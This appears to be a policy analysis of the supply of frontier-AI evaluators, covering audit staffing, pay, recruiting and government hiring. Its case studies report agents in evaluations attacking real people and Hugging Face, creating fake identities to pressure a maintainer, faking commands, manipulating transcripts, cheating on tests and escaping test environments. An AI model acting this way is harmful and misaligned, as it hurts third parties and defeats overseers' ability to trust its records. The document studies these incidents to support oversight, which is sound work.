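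Nobody seems to have counted the open evaluation jobs across the field, and a count would be hard to make. NIST can hire several people through a single notice, and employers advertise similar work under different titles, such as red teaming, preparedness or evaluation infrastructure.

Even an accurate count would need a second figure, the time it takes to fill a job:

average number of openings = hires per month × months to fill each job

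A single count of job openings can't show whether evaluators are scarce, because fast growth also produces many openings. An employer that hires 24 evaluators a year and takes three months to fill each job has six openings on a typical day, even if it has many good applicants. It would have 18 if each job took nine months to fill, but it would also have 18 if it hired 72 people a year and still filled each job in three months.

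UK AISI's early recruitment is some evidence against a severe shortage, at least at that time. In February 2024, AISI reported that it had taken on 23 researchers since October, despite being a new organization on a government budget. Competition for such people may well be stronger now.

### Pay

An engineer who earns $400,000 at an AI company (an invented figure) would take a pay cut of about half to join UK AISI, even at its usual maximum of about $195,000. Equity could widen the gap. CAISI's recruits must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting, and someone who owns shares in an AI developer might have to sell them or stay out of work that affects that company.

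There are no comparable figures for evaluators at companies, nonprofits and governments, so the size of the pay gap is uncertain. Brundage and colleagues want a private nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, partly because it could pay more than a government agency. They consider higher pay critical when overseeing a lucrative industry.

Some people do take less money for this work. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times, but one case is weak evidence of how many others would do the same.

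A pay gap is better evidence of where evaluators work than of how many exist. If UK AISI doubled its salaries, it could probably hire more evaluators from companies and nonprofits, but those employers would have fewer. The total would grow only if the higher pay attracted people from the wide pool, such as penetration testers, and somebody trained them.

### How many people audits would need

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident the auditors are in their conclusions:

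- **AAL-1, limited assurance:** Auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. They test it through the developer's programming interface, with safety filters on and off, and largely take the developer's word about everything else.
- **AAL-2, moderate assurance:** Auditors spend months on one or more systems and on the company's practices. They repeat some of the developer's own evaluations, interview staff and check that the model they tested is the one the developer has released.
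- **AAL-3, high assurance:** Auditors oversee the company continuously for several years, with full access to its models and the authority to examine any area of concern.
- **AAL-4, very high assurance:** Several independent teams try to detect active deception by the company, using unannounced inspections and checks on its computing hardware.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They loosely estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and either of the higher levels several million dollars a year. They attached "very high uncertainty" to all these figures.

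To convert these costs into staff time, we assume that a person-year costs $300,000, including overheads, and ignore the cost of computing. An AAL-1 audit then takes one to two person-years. If six developers each release four models a year, auditing all 24 releases takes 24 to 48 person-years. The table shows how this changes at higher levels, where we take "several million" to mean $3 million to $5 million.

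| Level | What auditors cover | Person-years per audit | Person-years annually for six developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Every release | 1–2 | 24–48 |
| AAL-2 | Each company once a year | 3.3 or more | 20 or more |
| AAL-2 | Every release | 3.3 or more | 80 or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | Each company continuously | 10–17 a year | 60–100 |

The frequency of audits matters as much as their level. An annual AAL-2 audit of each company could take less work than an AAL-1 audit of every release, but its findings might be out of date after the next release. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, with further checks after releases or serious incidents.

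They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If three of the six developers had AAL-2 audits of every release and the other three had AAL-1 audits, the total would be 52 to 64 person-years, or more if the AAL-2 audits cost over $1 million each.

Assuming that a person-year costs $200,000 raises the AAL-1 total to between 36 and 72 person-years, and assuming $500,000 lowers it to between 14 and 29.

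Evaluators also can't spend all their time on audits, because they need to write new tests as models improve. If audits took half their time, the 24 to 48 person-years would require 48 to 96 people. That is at least two thirds of the third-party evaluators outside government if there are only 70 of them, but less than 40% if there are 250. Security auditors, corporate governance specialists and others outside the narrow pool could do some of the work.

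### Laws and pledges

The Federation of American Scientists lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among the laws making evaluation a core part of AI governance. Illinois's SB 315 may add to the demand for audits. California's SB 813, on recognizing independent verifiers, and AB 1405, on registering AI auditors, mainly concern who does the auditing.

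The number of laws is a poor guide to how many evaluators they will occupy. The EU's code, for example, excuses developers who can't find suitable external evaluators, so a shortage could reduce outside testing without any visible vacancy.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors, but the Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary. A company might meet its terms by hiring a large accounting firm to review its internal controls, which would require few or no AI evaluators.

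Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to embed outside evaluators, and this work is already taking up people from the narrow pool. Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI will supply two person-years over four months if they work there full-time. METR's six researchers with access to Anthropic would supply another six if they did nothing else for a year. The total would be eight person-years, a third of the lower AAL-1 estimate.

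### Testing Mythos in April

The New York Times reported that UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. The testing may have taken longer, since the institute could have had access before the announcement.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. In ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps. UK AISI estimated that the same attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

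Designing a simulation like this takes considerable expertise, but the institute could do most of that work in advance. By March, it had tested seven other models on two simulated networks. The quick results therefore don't show that it had a large team available in April. The tests were also limited because the simulated network had no active defenders or security tools, and adding realistic defenses would require more work from cybersecurity specialists.

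It isn't clear how many people tested Mythos or what other work they put aside.

### Running 122 tests in July

From 25 to 28 July, UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times using seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

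AISI detected the problem through general security monitoring on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team began to review the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. So AISI had enough people to respond quickly, but it had no dedicated system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. It also acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider giving the agents internet access as models became more capable. AISI did not attribute this delay to a lack of staff, though an overworked team might easily neglect that kind of review.

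The incident took much more staff time afterwards. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while several teams improved security, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute resumed most evaluation activity only around 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident. Some testing continued in the meantime, since it published a simulated test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

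The number of people who worked on the response isn't clear either, but it was at least six. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up, has six authors, including Davies, the red team leader. If 15 people had spent half their time on the response for nine weeks (invented numbers), it would have taken about one and a half person-years, as much as a typical AAL-1 audit. A count of evaluators wouldn't show that lost time, because they all still had the same jobs.

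### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during tests on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a specific software vulnerability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three people: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and working for METR under contract. OpenAI provided data and made nine researchers available for detailed conversations.

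The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, or 18 person-days. They published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after the first visit. If all three had worked full-time for those four weeks, the investigation would have taken about 60 person-days, or roughly a quarter of a person-year. The report is 91 pages long, according to Platformer.

The investigators could not have read all the evidence themselves. It included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). At an average of one million tokens each, probably an underestimate, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 35 person-years. The investigators instead had AI agents search the transcripts and summarize what they found.

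It isn't clear what other work the three put aside. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for the investigation, so it had to cover its staff's time from other funds. Three people are also a noticeable loss for an organization with fewer than 30 technical staff.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. If each investigation took a quarter of a person-year, investigating all 44 would take 11 person-years. The actual need would be lower, since METR wants deep investigations only of the most serious cases. But an investigation can't wait until an auditor is free, so some experienced people would need to be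 available at short notice.

### Limits other than staff

Evaluators often complain about a lack of time and model access rather than a lack of colleagues. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limit prevents them from running large tests. Computing costs are also rising as tests get longer.

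If those limits come first, hiring more evaluators would do little good. METR's work at OpenAI is a useful test because the team stayed at three people while its access improved. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million and expanded the main set of transcripts from about 285 to 1,196, which let the team examine far more evidence.

More time at OpenAI also helped. The company originally planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice. Cotra recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the investigators learned only on their second-to-last day how hard the agents had tried to manipulate their own transcripts. They would probably have missed this if the investigation had ended after the first visit.

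However, a short testing window can itself create a shortage of people. Suppose an audit takes one person-year, or about 230 working days. Eight people could finish it in six weeks, but finishing in two weeks would take 23, nearly METR's whole technical staff. Those 23 people might spend much of their time waiting if they had to share one restricted connection.

Some useful work can be done quickly. Davies and his red team needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot to provide hacking tips. But if they had failed, six hours of testing would have been weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

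Computing can also cost about as much as staff. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing during the Hugging Face investigation, more than the low estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. If computing accounted for half the price of AAL-1 audits, the 24 releases would need only 12 to 24 person-years. OpenAI gave METR the computing for free, which saves money but makes an evaluator more dependent on the developer.

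Good test material may also be expensive. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten would cost the same as 1.7 to 3.3 person-years of staff time.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to companies sharing their models voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that companies also choose their outside testers. A few well-known organizations could therefore be overloaded while equally able evaluators elsewhere have no access to a model.

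The evidence on testing just before a release favors Axios's explanation that time and access run out before staff do. Most of this evidence comes from testers, who might blame companies too readily, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports the explanation. Staff are more likely to be the main limit on continuous audits, where auditors have broad access and no release date to meet. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants more testing during training because a misaligned model could cause harm before its release. Such testing would ease the time pressure but require more hours from evaluators.

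### Automated tools and models that cheat

UK AISI has released software that could reduce the work an evaluation takes. Its program optstop ends a test once the result is precise or stable enough, which saves compute. Another program, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to investigate closely.

Automated scanning can save even more labor. After the July incident, UK AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, as reported in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Of the 122 July runs, 10 had unsanctioned actions. If the scan had flagged the same share of the old transcripts, people would have had about 3,300 to check, which would have taken nearly two person-years at an hour each. If it had flagged 1%, the checking would have taken 400 hours.

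Someone also has to check the unflagged transcripts for problems the scan missed. If a person reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no problems, up to about 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one, at 95% confidence. In a set of nearly 37,000, that is around 370 transcripts. A sample of this size could be enough to estimate how common a behavior is, but it would be a poor way to find a single serious attack.

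METR's investigation shows how much checking AI assistants can need. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to understand. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without the assistants.

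Cheating by the models under test adds to the work. UK AISI said in a post on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples METR found were small and easy to spot, but evaluators can no longer assume that a transcript is an accurate record.

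The model's stated reasoning can also be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where its answer to a direct question was that an attack would harm real people. An automated reviewer that accepted the model's explanation could wrongly dismiss an attack as harmless, so an experienced person should check such cases.

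The tests also need more checking. The ExploitGym paper estimates that roughly 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat. In some of UK AISI's July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute is now adding checks that its tasks have a valid solution. A program can do some of this checking, but a cybersecurity specialist may need days to establish whether a task that nobody has solved is possible.

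Automation will probably reduce the number of people needed to run routine tests and do the first reading of transcripts. It is less likely to reduce the need for people who can design a sound test or recognize a misleading result, and more capable models may increase that need. Hiring many junior evaluators would do little to relieve a shortage of these people.

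## How many people a government could obtain

A government that wants experienced evaluators has to find them among the 180 to 700 people in the combined tally. It could probably get a few within weeks, and between 2 and about 50 within a year. UK AISI has added about 34 technical staff a year, which is within that range. The American center, CAISI, went through two directors between April and July 2026 and had no permanent director in November.

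An estimate like this starts with a pool of people and multiplies it by the share who pass each test. The two cases below are illustrations with invented inputs. They reduce the pool for nationality and security clearance, then for conflicts of interest, and finally for whether people would be released by their employers and willing to serve:

- Low: 300 people × 0.4 eligible × 0.5 without a conflict × 0.1 released and willing = 6
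- High: 1,000 people × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 168

The tally can replace the first number. Governments already employ 70 to 200 of the evaluators it counts, which leaves 112 in the low column and 491 in the high one. The other inputs are harder to replace because very few have been measured.

### Nationality and security clearance

US agencies can generally hire only citizens into the civil service, and anyone who tests models on classified systems needs a clearance, which can take months. Britain has been more flexible for at least some jobs. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, is American. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire more people.

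The American center also has ways to work with people it doesn't employ. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a call for experts from December 2025, lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as well as federal jobs. A foreign engineer might be able to contribute as a guest researcher or through a nonprofit, although probably not to a classified test.

There seem to be no published figures on evaluators' nationalities. Most of the well-known testing organizations are in the United States or Britain, but their location doesn't establish their evaluators' nationalities. The shares of 0.4 and 0.7 are therefore guesses.

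### Conflicts of interest

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining the institute, a choice he called "expensive" but thought was right. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Ignoring dilution, $10,000 of shares at the first valuation would be worth as much as $2.25 million at the second.

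Company researchers whose pay includes shares face a similar choice. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. Although he left to warn about the pressure to race rather than to join a government, his case shows that some people will accept a large loss, but not how many.

Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood write in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that AI experts hesitate to join the government because American rules would require them to divest most of their equity in private technology companies. Selling these shares can take time because they don't trade on an exchange and the company may restrict sales.

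An evaluator who kept Anthropic shares would still have some conflict of interest even if they stayed out of tests of Anthropic's models, because a harsh finding about an OpenAI model might help Anthropic. An institute that tests models from all the main developers would therefore have little evaluation work for such a person.

Company staff make up 40% of the 112 people in the tally's low column and 48% of the 491 in its high column. If they all own shares in their employer, at most about 60% of the low count and 52% of the high count have no financial conflict. The real figure is probably a bit lower, because some evaluators at nonprofits used to work for developers and may have kept their equity. The 0.8 in the illustration is therefore too high for people who haven't yet sold their equity.

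### Release by the employer

An employee can usually resign to join the government, so an employer's consent matters mainly when the government wants to borrow someone. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US agency can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, and share the cost with the employer. The act doesn't cover ordinary companies, but a Pentagon exchange program does, and Salvador and colleagues want to expand it.

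They also suggest wider use of "special government employees", who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. That is about half a working year, enough for several evaluations, but the arrangement doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

Borrowing someone from a nonprofit doesn't always avoid a possible conflict of interest. When Ben Buchanan joined the Biden administration on loan, Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Buchanan came from CSET, a Georgetown research center that got almost all its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding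 round. A strict ethics office might reasonably ask about such a connection, even if the person on loan owned no shares.

Recent agreements with developers are the best evidence of how many people a testing organization will spare. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI, and METR has six researchers with employee-level access to Anthropic. Each organization has a technical staff of 27, so six people is about 22% of it. Both organizations get unusual access to a developer in return. A government that couldn't offer something comparable would probably get a smaller share.

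### Willingness to serve at government pay

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants an organization that can bring in talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported.

Federal jobs pay far less than jobs in the AI industry. Salvador and colleagues report that most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, or $250,600 with awards and bonuses, while even median software engineers in the AI industry earn over $500,000. A two-year tour in government would cost such an engineer at least $500,000 before tax. Even so, many people at UK AISI have turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages, according to The New York Times.

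General interest in government technology jobs is high. The US Tech Force, a program announced in December 2025 for cohorts of 1,000 fellows, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But expressing interest takes little effort, and most of those people have probably never tested a frontier model. An agency that can train recruits could benefit from this interest, but the figure can't be used to estimate what share of experienced evaluators would work for a government.

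### The estimate with better inputs

The table combines the tally with the limit on conflicts. The shares for eligibility and for release and willingness are still the invented ones.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators outside government | 112 | 491 | 4.4 |
| Eligible by nationality and clearance | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Free of conflicts | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Released and willing within a year | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
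| **Recruits within a year** | **2** | **54** | **24** |

The size of the pool is the largest source of uncertainty, so a proper census would narrow the range more than better data on any other input. But a government can't change that size much within a year. Of the things it can change, release and willingness matter most. In the high case, dropping every nationality and clearance requirement would raise the total from 54 to 77, and resolving every conflict would raise it to 103. If everyone eligible and free of conflicts agreed to come, the total would be 179.

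A government that needed people within weeks would mostly have to borrow them from the 67 to 254 third-party evaluators, academics and independent researchers, because nobody would have time to sell shares or go through a normal hiring process. If 70% of the larger number were eligible and their organizations lent 22% of those, the government would have 39 people. If 40% of the smaller number were eligible and their organizations lent 5% of those, it would have one. The number is probably closer to one than to 39, because METR and Apollo have already lent people to other projects and getting 39 would require every organization to lend at once.

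A government could get more help within weeks from its own employees, such as chemists at national laboratories, who already have citizenship, a clearance and a government salary. Most would need to work with an experienced evaluator.

### When the factors are connected

Multiplying the shares works only if each is measured among the people who passed the previous tests. The last share, for example, should be the proportion willing among people who are eligible and have no conflict of interest. Using a share of the whole pool instead assumes that willingness has nothing to do with nationality or shareholdings.

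Suppose there are 100 eligible evaluators. Half work at companies and own shares, half work at nonprofits and own none, and 30 of the 100 would work for the government. Multiplying 100 by 0.5 and 0.3 gives 15 recruits, but the actual number depends on where those 30 work. If they all work at nonprofits, the government can hire all 30. If they all work at companies, it can't hire any of them until they have sold their shares.

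The high case in the table could change just as much. With the same three shares, anywhere from 0 to 147 people could pass every test, depending on how much the groups overlap. The true figure is more likely to be above 54 than below it, because people at universities and nonprofits own less stock and have already accepted lower pay than companies offer.

Employers may be least willing to release people when a government most needs them, because the employers need those people at the same time. After the July 2026 incidents, officials had good reason to want more evaluators, but Anthropic was moving engineers to safety work and METR's investigators were busy at OpenAI.

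### Who loses the person a government gains

A recruit adds one person to the government that hires them, but often adds nobody to the world's supply of evaluators.

| Source of one recruit | Change in all evaluators | Change in evaluators independent of developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR or another third-party organization | 0 | 0 |
| An ally's institute | 0 | 0 |
| An AI company | 0 | +1 |
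| The wide pool, after training | +1 | +1 |

If a government hired 20 evaluators, with 10 from third-party organizations, 4 from an ally and 6 from AI developers (invented numbers), the total number of evaluators wouldn't change, but the number working independently of developers would rise by 6. Those 6 would be the most likely to own shares they would need to sell, or to have to evaluate the work of former colleagues.

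Some of the zeros in the table are too low. An evaluator who moves from METR to a government may get access to classified information that METR can't have, and METR may train a replacement. Short exchanges between allies can also spread skills. Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 meant to allow transfers of experts between their institutes.

A small organization like METR can hardly spare experienced people, whereas a company can reassign an engineer to replace a tester. Hiring testers from companies therefore does less damage to the overall supply, provided the government can deal with their conflicts of interest.

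### How fast UK AISI grew

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began as a government taskforce. Its progress reports and later staffing figures give enough dates to work out how fast it grew.

| Date | Technical staff or recruitment |
| --- | --- |
| Late June 2023 | Start, 11 weeks before the first progress report |
| 30 October 2023 | Research team's capacity tripled since September |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October |
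| 20 May 2024 | Over 30 researchers |
| June 2026 | Over 100 technical staff |

If the taskforce began with no researchers, it gained 30 in its first 11 months, or about 33 a year, and 70 in the next 25 months, or about 34 a year. The rates are similar partly by luck, since "over 30" and "over 100" are round minimums, but there is no sign that growth sped up as the institute became better known and better funded.

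These gains are net of departures. If a fifth of an average staff of 65 left each year (an invented rate), the institute would have needed to hire 47 people a year to gain 34. If half to two thirds of the staff test models, as guessed earlier, the institute would have gained 17 to 22 testers a year.

That is well within the estimate of 2 to 54, but it is an imperfect test of the estimate. The New York Times describes staff from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, and many of them had probably never evaluated a frontier model before they joined. Many of UK AISI's evaluators therefore seem to have become qualified after joining. A government that hired only people already in the narrow pool might well have built its team more slowly.

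UK AISI also recruited in bursts. Adding 23 researchers in about 14 weeks would be equivalent to 85 a year, far above the long-run average. A new organization can fill many jobs at once, especially if it has been interviewing for months, but the institute didn't keep up that pace.

### The American hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 began a "National AI Talent Surge" across the federal government. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reported at least 172 hires in the first five months and plans for at least 72 more by the end of August. The plan apparently succeeded, since OPM (2024), the government's personnel office, reported more than 250 hires in a year.

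That is about seven times UK AISI's yearly gain, but few of the recruits seem to have evaluated frontier models. Besides AI jobs, the task force counted "AI-enabling" roles such as lawyer, product manager and technical recruiter. One of the larger projects aimed to bring 50 technologists into the Department of Homeland Security to work on problems such as border security and air travel. Other projects used AI to reduce Social Security waiting times and help veterans track their medical care, as Bennett reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*.

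Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped hire about 250 of these experts, estimated in April 2025 that about 10% of them, or 25 people, were still in the federal government. She made this estimate after resigning 23 days into the new administration, but other former officials also told Bennett that most of the recruits had quickly been pushed out.

Recent technology hires left the government mainly because they were dismissed, not because of pay. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed hundreds of them as part of wider cuts to staff who were on probation or had fixed terms. The government had used temporary appointments and direct hiring to bring people in quickly, and recent or temporary employees were among the easiest to dismiss.

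The cuts also threatened the center that tested models, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Lawfare (2025) described a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the institute's parent agency, and cited a warning that this could "gut" the institute.

The estimate of 2 to 54 recruits doesn't allow for people leaving. At the surge's retention rate, 54 recruits would soon fall to about 5. A change of administration with mass dismissals is an extreme case, but the dismissals could also put off future candidates. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the Biden White House's AI office, expects many people to "think twice" about government work after them.

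### CAISSI's directors and departures in 2026

The center lost two directors within about three months. The first was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing he had worked at Anthropic.

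The Commerce Department described it differently. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official said that Burns was still being onboarded when the department "decided to move in a different direction". Neither version suggests that he lacked the technical ability for the job.

If having worked at Anthropic disqualifies people, the American government has far fewer company evaluators to choose from. Anthropic had 44% of the company safety staff in McAleese's count and 32% in Glass.ai's. But the rule may apply only to directors, and having worked for another developer clearly isn't disqualifying. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still the center's head of AI safety in July.

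Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July. The administration didn't explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The Associated Press didn't say how many other people had left the center, so it isn't clear whether the technical staff has grown or shrunk since July.

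Under the October plan, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. According to CNA, a White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to AI decisions. By November, the White House had asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices.

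Supporters of the change think it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the center had little influence on the main decisions about frontier models earlier in the year. Capable people may be more willing to accept a government salary if officials act on their findings.

Critics worry, with some reason, that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Cairncross was among the officials behind the June halt to the center's public assessments, which was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order. The center had not resumed publishing by November. An evaluator who could publish at METR or UK AISI might reasonably prefer to work there.

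The effect on staffing depends partly on what the three officials do next. The government loses nothing if they keep directing evaluations from a different office, but the center probably loses some of its most experienced people if they become policy advisers.

Money also limits how many people the center could add. At about $450,000 per person, the extra $10 million a year in the bill before Congress would pay for 22 more people, or 11 if the money also has to replace the center's temporary loan. The bill would also write the center's role into law. Transformer suggests this might make the center more stable and so help it attract talent.
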